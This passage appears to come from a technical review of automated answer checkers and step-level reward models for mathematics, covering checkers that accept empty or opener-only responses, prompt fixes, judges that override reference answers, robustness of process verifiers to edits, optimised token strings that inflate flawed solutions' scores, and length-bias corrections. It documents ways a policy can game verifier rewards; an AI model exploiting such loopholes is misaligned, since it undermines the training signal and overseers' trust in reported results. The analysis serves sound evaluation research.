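| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 | 76.9 → 41.5 |

The overall rate fell for three of the four checkers and more than tripled for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the improvement for Qwen2.5-72B came from Multi-subject RLVR, where its rate dropped from 51.4% to 5.3%. On GSM8K, three of the four checkers got worse.

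Reasoning and voting changed together in this experiment, so the results cannot separate their effects. Simple arithmetic suggests that voting alone would do little. If a checker returns YES for a particular empty response 90% of the time, and its five judgements are independent, the majority will be YES 99% of the time. If it returns YES 30% of the time, the majority will be YES 16% of the time. Voting makes the checker's more frequent verdict more frequent still, so it corrects occasional mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. Judgements sampled from one model are also not independent, and Zhao and colleagues used a low sampling temperature (0.2), which makes the five more alike. Even a panel of different models may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Kohli (2026) in which the errors of nine leading models overlapped so heavily that the panel was equivalent to about two independent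 votes.

After the change, all four checkers accepted empty responses most often on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, less often on MATH, and least often on AIME, the hardest. They therefore made the most errors on the problems they were most likely to be able to solve. Before the change, only Qwen2.5-72B showed this order.

### Removing the question from the prompt

Zhao and colleagues also tried a prompt containing only the response and the reference answer. Detecting that a response of a colon differs from a reference answer of "18" should rarely require the question.

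| Question set | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 0.0 | 12.8 → 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 → 2.8 | 22.1 → 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 0.0 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 → 4.9 | 9.0 → 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 → 50.1 | 15.2 → 2.3 |

For these two models, removing the question from the prompt worked far better on mathematics than step-by-step judging, which had lowered only one of the six rates. The shorter prompt also costs less to run. But Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the empty responses on NaturalReasoning, where the reference answers are often long prose passages.

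The comparison covers only false positives, so it doesn't show how many correct answers a checker rejects because of the shorter prompt. The number is probably small for numerical answers, but sometimes the checker needs information from the question. If the question asks for a speed in metres per second and the reference gives only a number, a correct response in kilometres per hour may look wrong without the question. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out for mathematics and advise caution elsewhere.

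### Why a checker accepts an empty response

Zhao and colleagues attribute the largest models' errors to solving the problem themselves. Such a checker compares its own answer with the reference, finds that they match, and outputs YES without using the response. They saw Claude 4 do this on some questions, against its instructions, but rarely saw it in other models. A checker might also make this mistake without writing out a full solution, by recognising the reference as a plausible answer to the question and outputting YES for that reason.

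Alternatively, the checker may associate an opener with the start of a good solution. "Let's solve this problem step by step." often precedes correct work in a language model's training text, so the phrase could raise the probability of YES as any other shortcut would.

If the checker accepts empty responses because it solves the problem itself, acceptance should depend on whether it can solve that question, and the wording of the response should hardly matter. If it responds to stock openers instead, the wording should matter a great deal, and the checker should accept punctuation less often than phrases.

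On mathematics, the no-question result favours the first explanation. A checker cannot solve a problem it has not seen, and Qwen2.5-72B makes almost no errors when the question is removed. Its acceptance rate for a comma on GSM8K fell from 86.6% to 0.0%. A comma does not resemble the opening of a solution, so a preference for openers could not have produced the original rate. The step-by-step results also favour the first explanation. When allowed to reason, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a comma on 96.1% of GSM8K questions and "Solution" on 96.2%, so the content of the response made practically no difference.

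Solving the problem cannot be the whole explanation, because particular strings have an effect of their own in other checkers. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 53.6% of GSM8K questions and a comma on 0.3%. The questions and references were identical, so GPT-4o was equally able to solve the questions in both cases. General-Verifier's preference for "Thought process:" on AIME is even stronger, and it is prompted explicitly not to solve the question.

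The no-question result is also consistent with the opener explanation. An opener introduces a solution to a problem, so it may lose its association with correct work when the prompt contains no problem. Removing the question also simplifies the task, often to comparing a word with a number. Any of these changes could reduce the errors, and the experiment can't separate their effects because it made them all at once.

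Neither explanation accounts for the errors that remain on NaturalReasoning. Without the question in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B has no problem to solve, yet it accepts a comma on 50.8% of the items. It accepts "Let's solve this problem step by step." on only 40.8%, although a preference for openers would produce the opposite result. The layout of the prompt may contribute, because the reference answer comes directly after the response and a model could read "Solution" and the reference below it as a single answer. This would also fit the high acceptance of a blank space, which leaves the reference as the only answer in the prompt. Moving the reference above the response would test this.

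An experiment with factual questions provides better evidence that checkers rely on their own knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told thirteen models to grade by the given reference. For example, if the correct answer to a question is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the reference might be changed to "Jens Lehmann". The checker should then accept Lehmann and reject Buffon.

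Many checkers could not follow a reference that contradicted the answer they would give. On SciQ, a set of science questions, replacing each reference with a random answer of the same type cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 92.7% to 35.1%. Half of the test answers matched the new reference, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 50%. To score 35.1%, Qwen2.5-72B must have accepted at least about 30% of the answers that contradicted the reference in its prompt. The loss nearly disappeared when the replacement was the checker's own mistaken answer, which shows that these models can compare an answer with a reference when the reference matches the answer they would give.

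As in the tests with empty responses, larger models still had the problem, and step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. For GPT-4o on SciQ, reasoning increased the loss from random replacements from 48.7 to 66.2 points but reduced the loss from plausible ones from 22.0 to 17.8. Newer reasoning models did much better. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points with random replacements on SciQ. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points, while the version that reasons at length before answering lost 13.8.

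These results make it more credible that a checker can substitute its own answer for the comparison it was asked to make, but they do not show that this is why it accepts a colon. Lee and colleagues used complete sentences as answers, and the most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the replaced reference. A more direct test would combine the two designs by giving the checker a question, a wrong reference and an empty response. A checker that solves the problem should output NO, because its own answer disagrees with the reference, while one that responds to the opener should still output YES.

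### Retests with models from 2026

All the checkers that Zhao and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. Lyu, Zhao and Qin ran a similar test in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), using 471 mathematics problems and fourteen deceptive or empty responses, and included two models released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, the word "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other twelve responses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of the problems and a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7%.

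Both models reject the best-known opener almost every time, a large improvement on Qwen2.5-72B. Zhao and colleagues' ten responses did not include the brace, so a retest limited to those ten could have missed Qwen3.6's weakness. A low acceptance rate on published strings is therefore only weak evidence that a checker rejects empty responses in general.

The prompt for both models left out the question, so the brace's success is hard to attribute to a checker solving the problem. Qwen2.5-7B, an older model that Lyu and colleagues also tested without the question, accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems. In Zhao and colleagues' no-question test, the same model accepted the same response on 12.1% of MATH problems and on none from GSM8K or AIME. The two studies used different problem sets and prompts, and the wording of the instructions or the required form of the verdict probably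 accounts for much of the gap. Removing the question worked well with Zhao and colleagues' prompt, but it does not protect a checker under every prompt.

Their retest covers two open models from a single family and none of the proprietary models released in 2026, so the rates for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet describe only those versions. xVerify, a small specialised checker with half a billion parameters, accepted each of the fourteen responses on at most 0.4% of the problems.

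## Scores after rewording a solution and after breaking its logic

Step verifiers usually score full solutions, so editing a real solution is a more realistic test than submitting an empty one. Tiwari and colleagues built PRM-BiasBench to do this, using the solutions in ProcessBench. The benchmark contains thousands of pairs of original and edited versions and covers eight kinds of edit. Four kinds change only the wording or arrangement of the solution. The other four insert an unsupported assumption, change the numbers in the question, swap in an unrelated question, or remove the question.

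The table shows the average change in the whole solution's score, with the standard deviation in brackets. A negative number means the score fell.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Lengthen the steps | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Shorten the steps | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reorder clauses within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
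| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Change the question's numbers | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Remove the question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

### Rewording

Rewording changed the average score by at most 0.04. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these verifiers have largely overcome the preferences for length and style seen in reward models that score whole responses. Other work supports this contrast. *reWordBench* reports that leading general-purpose reward models get substantially worse when their inputs are reworded without a change in meaning. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues find that reward models withstand altered inputs in objective domains but are brittle in subjective ones, and mathematics is highly objective.

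All eight averages for rewording are slightly negative. Lengthening and shortening both lowered the score, so these results show no preference for longer text at the level of whole solutions. The falls may be partly due to many originals already scoring near 1, which left little room to rise. They may also have occurred because GPT-4o wrote the edits, and its phrasing may be less familiar to the verifiers than that of the models that wrote the solutions.

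Small changes can still affect best-of-N selection, because a drop of 0.04 would put a solution that scored 0.91 below one that scored 0.88. When GPT-4o shortened the steps, Skywork's score changes had a standard deviation of 0.07, so shifts of this size must have been common.

Some of the stability may also come from solutions that were already wrong. In the paper's example of a lengthened step, the original divides both sides of 8x = 12 by 4 and concludes that x = 3, although the answer is 1.5. The longer version repeats the mistake. A good verifier should score both versions near zero, but so would a verifier that gave every solution to this problem a low score. Stability is more informative when the original is correct and scores well.

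### Inserted assumptions and changed numbers

The two verifiers differ most on inserted assumptions, where the average score fell by 0.78 for Qwen and by 0.15 for Skywork. In an example from Tiwari and colleagues, the altered solution to a problem about the remainder after division by 20 assumes without support that both a and b exceed 20.

At least part of this gap may come from the scoring rules, since one bad step is enough to lower Qwen's minimum but not necessarily Skywork's final estimate of success. If the rest of the solution ignores the inserted assumption and still reaches the right answer, a high final score is a reasonable estimate, even though the reasoning contains an unjustified claim. Skywork's small drop therefore shows that it detects this flaw poorly, but it may still estimate success correctly.

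A sentence that GPT-4o inserts into another model's solution may look out of place whether or not it is false, which could also explain Qwen's large fall. Agrawal and colleagues avoided artificial edits when they built training pairs for PRISM, partly because such edits can leave superficial traces that a verifier may learn to exploit. These traces could affect test scores too. Inserting a true but equally abrupt sentence would show how much of the 0.78 comes from the false assumption itself.

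Changing the numbers in the question leaves the solution's wording intact, so there is no inserted sentence to detect. The solution now answers the wrong problem, so its chance of success should be close to zero. With this change, Qwen's average score fell by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45.

These two falls are hard to compare because the table gives only changes, not starting scores. Scores cannot go below zero, so the original solutions must have averaged at least 0.85 with Qwen, but only at least 0.45 with Skywork. If Skywork's average started at 0.60, the fall would have removed three-quarters of it. If it started at 0.90, the fall would have removed half, and solutions that use the wrong numbers would still average 0.45.

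### Swapped and missing questions

Tiwari and colleagues' text and table conflict on how scores change when a solution is paired with a different question. In one example, a question about Jeff's walk to work is replaced with one about the lengths of two ropes, but the solution still calculates Jeff's mileage. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises such mismatches, with score changes peaking around −0.8, while Qwen mostly leaves the score unchanged. In the table, however, the average score falls by 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen, so Qwen appears to penalise mismatches more.

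The description of Qwen is consistent with the table, since the average and standard deviation would match the published values if 54% of its scores stayed the same and the rest fell by 0.70. Skywork's average change of −0.20 and standard deviation of 0.25 contradict its description, because they allow at most 15% of the scores to have fallen by 0.8 or more. Exchanging the two columns would raise that limit only to 35%, which is still too low. Skywork's entries for swapped and removed questions are identical, so one may be a copying error, but this is a guess.

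*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides some earlier, independent evidence. The researchers tested the Skywork verifiers with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and two verifiers based on Llama 3.1, one scoring steps and the other whole solutions. They removed the question, swapped it for another, or replaced its numbers with random ones. In separate tests, they removed the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

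The effect of each change was measured as the absolute difference between the scores before and after it, using 32 solutions per question. This shows how far the scores moved, but not whether they rose or fell. For the smaller Skywork verifier, removing the question had the least effect, swapping it had a moderate effect, and changing its numbers had the largest. The last two effects were clearest on GSM8K. Among the changes to the solution, leaving only the final answer had the largest effect.

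Tiwari and colleagues' table and text conflict on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model. Xu and colleagues' results favour the table, since Skywork's scores changed less with a completely unrelated question than with altered numbers. However, Xu and colleagues made this comparison with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

This order, if it holds, is strange because a solution about Jeff's commute is at least as wrong for a question about ropes as for a question with a longer commute. One possible explanation is that altered numbers create a specific contradiction between similar sentences, such as "3 miles" in the solution and "8 miles" in the question. An unrelated question may offer nothing to compare, so the verifier judges the solution mostly on its own.

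Xu and colleagues also tested whether these changes affect which solution a verifier selects. The table shows average accuracy across MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, calculated from their results for each set. The Skywork verifiers chose from 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama verifiers from 8 solutions by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Input to the verifier | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama, whole solution | Llama, steps |
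|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Full question and solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of solution removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of solution removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question swapped | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that verifiers mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the question. The Skywork results fit this conclusion, but selection with these verifiers improves accuracy by only 2 to 3 points, so differences of a few tenths may be noise. The Llama verifiers provide a more sensitive test. Removing the question reduced their improvement from selection by 29% and 23%, so they did use the question.

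A verifier can also do well without being given the question for legitimate reasons. Solutions often restate the quantities they use, and many errors are visible in the steps alone. All the candidates for one problem answer the same question, so checking their arithmetic may be enough to rank them.

The drop after swapping the question is not evidence of a fault either. None of the candidates answers the new question, so a perfect verifier would score them all near zero and select no better than chance. Three of the four verifiers selected at roughly chance level. The smaller Skywork verifier kept about half of its improvement, which suggests that it still scored better solutions higher but gave little weight to whether they matched the question.

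The effect of removing half of the solution is also hard to interpret, because cutting the second half usually removes the stated answer along with the reasoning, and the loss of either could change the score. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a similar problem in experiments that corrupt language models' chains of thought to see which steps matter. The steps that appeared most important changed when the answer text was moved. The paper did not test step verifiers, but it warns that their scores might reflect whether a step agrees with the stated answer rather than how much it contributes to reaching it. Repeating Xu and colleagues' test with the final answer kept in place would separate the two effects.

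### Whether these verifiers detect fluency

In a 2026 paper, Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current step verifiers work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". They base this on stable scores after rewording, missed logical errors, and experiments that optimise text against the verifier. A 2025 version of the study made the narrower claim that verifiers can overlook logical errors when a solution keeps a fluent structure.

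Stable scores after rewording don't show whether a verifier is detecting fluency or checking logic. GPT-4o's reworded solutions are as fluent and as valid as the originals, so a verifier that did only one or the other would still give them the same scores. A test that could distinguish the two would need valid but badly written solutions, with broken grammar or clumsy notation, and none of the eight edits produces these.

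Changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution lowered Qwen's score by 0.85 on average. The solution was just as fluent as before, so the score must depend partly on how the solution matches the question, not only on its fluency. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because a verifier could get the same result by checking whether the numbers in the solution also appear in the question.

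The missed logical errors are better evidence for Tiwari and colleagues' claim. Skywork's score fell by only 0.15 when the only change to the solution was an added false assumption, and according to the table, both verifiers often tolerated unrelated questions. Qwen's score fell by an average of 0.78 after a false assumption was added, but even Qwen missed some of these assumptions. Its average and standard deviation are consistent with 17% of scores staying the same and the rest falling by 0.94. In one figure caption, the paper describes Qwen as missing these assumptions, which contradicts the average fall. Qwen also accepted most of the incorrect steps in PRMBench, which is separate evidence of missed errors.

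A verifier that misses an error has failed to check the reasoning, but fluent wording may not be the cause. The error may be hard to detect, or the verifier may have learned from mislabelled steps. To test the effect of fluency, researchers could write the same logical error in both smooth and awkward prose. If the verifier consistently scored the smooth version higher, fluency would be influencing the score.

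In another experiment, Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimised the strings on eight solutions to AIME problems from 2024 and tested them on eight from 2025. A 100-token string raised the average score given by the smaller Skywork verifier from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork verifier's average rose slightly (0.320 to 0.377), and Qwen's fell slightly (0.287 to 0.245).

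The strings consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which Tiwari and colleagues interpret as evidence of fluency-weighted pattern matching. But a hundred optimised tokens do not form fluent prose, so the result is better evidence that the smaller verifier responds to particular tokens that often accompany mathematical reasoning, whether or not the whole text reads well. With only eight test solutions and one badly affected verifier, the result also provides little evidence about step verifiers in general.

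Qwen and Skywork clearly miss some logical errors, but they miss different ones. A single preference for fluent text would not explain that difference, so "fluency detector" is too broad a description of these results. Tiwari and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs add evidence about what happens when a policy learns from these scores.

### Reordered and repeated steps

PRM-BiasBench reorders clauses only within a step. Moving whole steps or adding new ones changes the structure of the solution more, and Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, found larger effects from such edits. They used three kinds:

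- Adding steps that restate earlier results, such as "Let me restate what we have so far".
- Reordering steps that do not depend on each other. For example, a solution that calculates a = 6 and then b = 4 can do so in either order before adding them.
- Adding confident phrases such as "Clearly" or "By definition" to the start of each step.

The test set contained 4,687 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to problems from MATH-500, GSM8K and PRMBench. Shihab and colleagues had the model introduce an error into the middle of about half the solutions while keeping the original style. They then scored every solution with five step verifiers and, for comparison, an ordinary language model prompted to act as a critic.

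They report the fall in the correlation between a verifier's scores and whether the final answers are correct, and the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10% of its original value. Each cell below gives the two measures in that order.

| Verifier | Original correlation | Restatements added | Steps reordered | Confident phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% | 0.015; 13.9% |
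| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% | 0.020; 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% | 0.010; 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% | 0.011; 6.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059; 1.9% | −0.014; 1.4% | 0.002; 2.8% |

Reordering affected Math-Shepherd and Skywork most, while restatements affected Qwen and DeepSeek most. RLHFlow looks stable, but its scores barely correlated with correctness even before the edits. Confident phrases had the smallest effect on the other four verifiers by both measures.

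The share of scores that rose by more than 10% can make the changes seem larger than they are, because even a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts. A solution that starts above 0.91 can never count, since its score cannot rise by 10%. The measure also ignores falls. For Math-Shepherd, restatements raised 22.4% of the scores by that much, yet the average score fell by 0.027. Reordering raised the average score by only 0.021.

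The method of combining step scores matters too. Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores for every verifier. If a solution has k steps and an edit adds m restatements, while the scores of the original steps stay the same, the average changes by

m / (k + m) × (average score of the restatements − average score of the original steps)

Suppose a solution's three steps average 0.70, and two added restatements average 0.95. The solution's mean score rises from 0.70 to 0.80, a gain of 14%, although no original step scores higher. If the solution's score were its lowest step score, the restatements would not change it. Qwen's sensitivity here is therefore compatible with its stability in PRM-BiasBench, where Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum and lengthened existing steps instead of adding new ones.

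Averaging cannot explain the effect of reordering in the same way, because the solution contains the same steps before and after, and the average would not change if each step kept its score. Reordering changes the average only because the verifier scores each step with the preceding text as input, so moving a step changes the context for the others.

Some of the reordered solutions may have been invalid, though. Three annotators checked 500 edited solutions and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, compared with 3.6% of those with restatements and 1.1% of those with confident phrases. Shihab and colleagues removed these invalid solutions, but the annotators did not check most of the test set. If a reordered solution uses a result before deriving it, a change in the verifier's score is justified. Two of the three reordering methods also relied on the verifier's own scores, moving the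 highest-scored step to the front or the end, so ordinary variation in the order of steps might have less effect.

Most worryingly, reordering the steps raised Math-Shepherd's scores for solutions with an inserted error but left its scores for correct solutions broadly unchanged. This suggests that Math-Shepherd detects some errors only when the steps appear in a familiar order. Shihab and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to random noise unrelated to correctness, but such noise would not raise the scores of wrong solutions in particular.

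The critic, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was much more stable, with its correlation falling by at most 0.014 from 0.340. However, its prompt asked for a score of either 1 or 0, so small changes in its judgement would often have left the score unchanged. The step verifiers' continuous scores reflect even small changes.

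## Whether longer steps receive higher scores

Published evidence conflicts on whether step verifiers give longer steps higher scores. Zheng and colleagues found that wordier versions of the same steps score higher, but Tiwari and colleagues found only a very slight drop in scores.

The suspicion that longer steps receive higher scores comes from research on preference reward models, which score a whole response by how much people are likely to prefer it. Developers use these models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between the lengths of 4,000 responses and the scores one such model gave them. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) concluded that RLHF relies to a surprising extent on making responses longer.

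More recent preference reward models are often biased against longer text. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how often five reward models preferred a correct GSM8K answer to an incorrect one. They then replaced the correct answer, averaging 171 words, with a wordier correct version averaging 477. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy, while several newer ones chose it less often. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. A bias towards longer text is therefore not inevitable, and evidence about one verifier may not apply to another.

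### The lengthening experiment

Zheng and colleagues started with existing solutions to problems from MATH500 and from GSM-Plus, a variant of GSM8K built to test robustness. They lengthened each step either by repeating its text or by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it to be slightly longer. They instructed DeepSeek-V3 to keep the number of steps the same and leave any mistakes in place. In a manual check of 300 lengthened steps, 95.3% kept their original meaning.

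One problem is to find the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3). The original first step is to figure out r, computed as √(0² + 3²) = 3. The rewritten step is to determine the value of r, with the same equation and an added note that it simplifies to 3. The mathematics is the same, but the rewritten step explains slightly more.

Zheng and colleagues report that the longer steps consistently scored higher. Their evidence is two plots of score against length, one for the original steps and one for DeepSeek's rewrites, both from a single verifier that the paper does not name. The plots support a claim about the direction of the effect in that verifier, but Zheng and colleagues give no average change alongside them to compare with Tiwari and colleagues' averages.

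### The causal diagram

To explain the result, Zheng and colleagues draw a diagram with two paths from a step to its score:

step → correctness → score

step → length → score

A good verifier would use only the first path. Length and correctness can still be correlated in this diagram, because the step's content determines both. Another arrow into the score represents other influences, such as fluency and problem type, which Zheng and colleagues consider minor.

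Their aim is to remove the contribution of the second path. In principle, this means scoring the step and then subtracting the score of a text with the same length but no correct content:

debiased score = score(content, length) − score(no content, same length)

The method has to estimate the second term, which cannot be observed directly because removing a step's content makes it a different step.

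Subtracting even a perfect estimate of the effect of length would remove that effect completely only if length added the same amount to every score. If padding raises the score of a sound step by 0.05 but that of an empty text by only 0.02, subtracting 0.02 leaves 0.03 of the increase.

### A fixed penalty for length

The simplest of the three corrections subtracts an amount proportional to the number of tokens in the step:

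r* = r − αℓ

Here r is the original score, ℓ is the length in tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies two values of α to four invented steps.

| Step | Tokens | Original score | α = 0.001 | α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and concise | 60 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.894 |
| The same step, padded | 140 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.916 |
| Faulty and short | 20 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.798 |
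| Sound and long | 200 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.930 |

With α = 0.001, the penalty correctly ranks the concise step above its padded version, but it also ranks the faulty step above the long, sound one. Lowering α to 0.0001 puts the sound step back above the faulty one, but it also puts the padded version back above the concise one.

The penalty reverses a ranking whenever α times the difference in length exceeds the difference in score. For these four steps, any α between about 0.0004 and 0.0008 would rank both pairs correctly. But if the faulty step had scored 0.88 and the long, sound one 0.90, α would have to stay below about 0.0001, too small to correct the padded pair. No single value of α works for every pair, because the penalty per token is the same whether the token adds to the argument or repeats it.

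When Zheng and colleagues varied α in their full method, 0.0001 worked best on solutions written by Llama-3-70B. On MATH500, accuracy was 49.2% at that value, 48.6% at 0.001, 42.4% at 0.01 and 38.8% at 0.1. The last two are below the 44.8% the verifier achieved without correction, so a strong penalty reduces accuracy more than the bias it is meant to remove.

### The bias estimator and joint training

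The second correction is a bias estimator, a small language model with half a billion parameters that learns how much of a score comes from length and wordy style. Zheng and colleagues give it a scrambled version of the step so that its output doesn't depend on the mathematics. They shift each token's ID number in the model's vocabulary at random by up to five places, which replaces most of the words with unrelated ones but keeps the number of tokens the same.

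The estimator's output b enters the final score as follows:

r* = r·σ(b) − c·σ(b) − αℓ

Here σ is the logistic function, and the constant c sets the strength of the correction. The first two terms combine into σ(b)(r − c), which makes the estimator's effect easier to see.

Zheng and colleagues recommend c = 1.1 as a general setting. Since r is always below 1.1, a higher σ(b) always lowers the final score, and the drop is largest for steps that the verifier already rates low. If σ(b) rises from 0.3 to 0.4, a step with r = 0.95 loses 0.015, while a step with r = 0.50 loses 0.06. With c = 0.7, the best setting for solutions by the MetaMath-Mistral-7B model, the same rise in σ(b) instead adds 0.025 to a step with r = 0.95.

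The estimator can be a separate addition to a finished verifier. The third correction, joint training, trains the verifier and the estimator together with this loss:

loss = cross-entropy(r·σ(b), label) + λ₁ρ₁² − λ₂ρ₂²

The cross-entropy term rewards agreement with the correctness labels. ρ₁ is the correlation between the verifier's scores and step length, and ρ₂ is the correlation between the estimator's output and step length. Training therefore discourages the verifier's scores from depending on length and encourages the estimator's output to depend on it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are 0.1 and 0.5. The paper's pseudocode reverses the sign of the last term, which would discourage the estimator's output from depending on length too, but the main text supports the version above.

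The last term squares the correlation, so it rewards an estimator equally whether its output rises or falls with length. With c = 1.1, an estimator whose output falls with length would favour long steps. The length terms do not prevent this, though the cross-entropy term may in practice.

#### When length is related to correctness

Pushing ρ₁ towards zero is a questionable goal, because an accurate verifier's scores may correlate with length. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) analysed 594,690 human-labelled steps from PRM800K, the dataset that Zheng and colleagues used to train their verifier. It used each step's type, position, length and difficulty to predict whether graders had marked it correct. The coefficient for the logarithm of length was 0.46. If this is an unscaled natural logarithm, doubling a step's length raises the odds of a "correct" label by about 38%.

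This is one way a verifier could learn to prefer longer steps even if every label is accurate. It also means that training a verifier's scores to be uncorrelated with length may remove some information about correctness.

The estimate is uncertain, though. Murugaboopathy and colleagues counted neutral steps as incorrect, and many neutral steps may be short remarks that make no progress. If so, the link between length and correctness labels would be weaker in training data that counts neutral steps as correct, as Lightman and colleagues preferred. The regression also gives identical coefficients for the intercept, computation steps and medium difficulty, which suggests that it could not properly separate some of its variables.

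Murugaboopathy and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the same steps. The coefficient for length in its ratings was only 0.03, so it gave longer steps much less extra credit than the human graders did. A verifier trained on ratings like GPT-5-mini's would be less likely to learn to favor long steps.

Fein and colleagues' correction for preference reward models avoids the problem with ρ₁ by comparing wordy and concise responses that are both correct. They take the model's internal representation h of each response, a long list of numbers, and subtract the average for concise responses from the average for wordy ones. Scaled to length one, this difference gives a direction p that represents wordiness. They then remove that direction before the model computes its score:

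h′ = h − (p·h)p

The method narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. Because the answers being compared are equally correct, the method is less likely to remove information about correctness. Fein and colleagues did not test it on step verifiers.

### Results in best-of-16 selection

Zheng and colleagues tested the corrections by having the verifier choose among 16 solutions to each problem. A solution's score was its lowest step score. The table shows the results for solutions by Llama-3-70B, with length averaged over the selected solutions.

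| Correction | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 length | GSM-Plus accuracy | GSM-Plus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 555.7 | 71.0% | 324.6 |
| Penalty only | 44.8% | 495.1 | 71.5% | 300.1 |
| Separate estimator only | 44.8% | 525.0 | 71.5% | 303.6 |
| Penalty and separate estimator | 48.0% | 370.4 | 72.1% | 258.6 |
| Joint training without penalty | 48.2% | 494.9 | 73.2% | 237.4 |
| Joint training with penalty | 49.2% | 313.2 | 73.8% | 202.5 |

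The full method raised accuracy on MATH500 by 4.4 points, or 22 of the 500 problems, and shortened the selected solutions by 44%. The penalty alone also shortened them but did not improve accuracy. Another table in the paper gives accuracy with the penalty alone as 43.2%, which would be a slight loss.

Most of the accuracy gain does not come from choosing shorter solutions. On MATH500, the penalty alone and joint training without the penalty selected solutions of almost the same average length, but joint training was 3.4 points more accurate. Adding the penalty to joint training shortened the selected solutions by another 182 units on average but raised accuracy by only one point. Joint training must also have changed which solutions the verifier rated as correct.

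The gains varied with the model that wrote the solutions. On MATH500, the full method added 0.2 points for MetaMath-Mistral-7B and 1.0 for MuggleMath-13B, two older models. It added 5.2 points for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 85.2% to 90.4%, and 2.0 for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 89.6% to 91.6%. Zheng and colleagues chose α and c using results on the same problem sets, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

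#### Why the test favours a length correction

The 16 candidates for each problem were eight original solutions and eight artificially lengthened versions with the same content. They therefore contained far more unnecessary text for a length correction to act on than ordinary samples would.

In this design, a correction can shorten the selected solutions without changing accuracy. This happens when it only makes the verifier choose an original solution over its own padded version, since both give the same answer. If padding raised every score by the same amount, it would not reduce accuracy even for a verifier that strongly prefers longer solutions, because the highest-scoring padded solution would be the padded version of the highest-scoring original.

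Padding lowers accuracy only when it raises some scores more than others. Suppose a correct solution scores 0.86 and a wrong one 0.80. If padding raises them to 0.88 and 0.90, the verifier selects the wrong solution. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from undoing such errors, which occur because the test includes padded solutions. A best-of-16 test with only ordinary solutions would show how much of the gain remains.

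#### Other verifiers and other tests

Zheng and colleagues also added the penalty and a separately trained estimator to three published verifiers. With Llama-3-70B solutions, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 45.0% to 49.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from 46.4% to 47.2% for Math-Shepherd and from 49.0% to 50.6% for EurusPRM. The correction usually helped, but with MetaMath-Mistral-7B solutions it lowered EurusPRM's accuracy from 43.2% to 42.0%.

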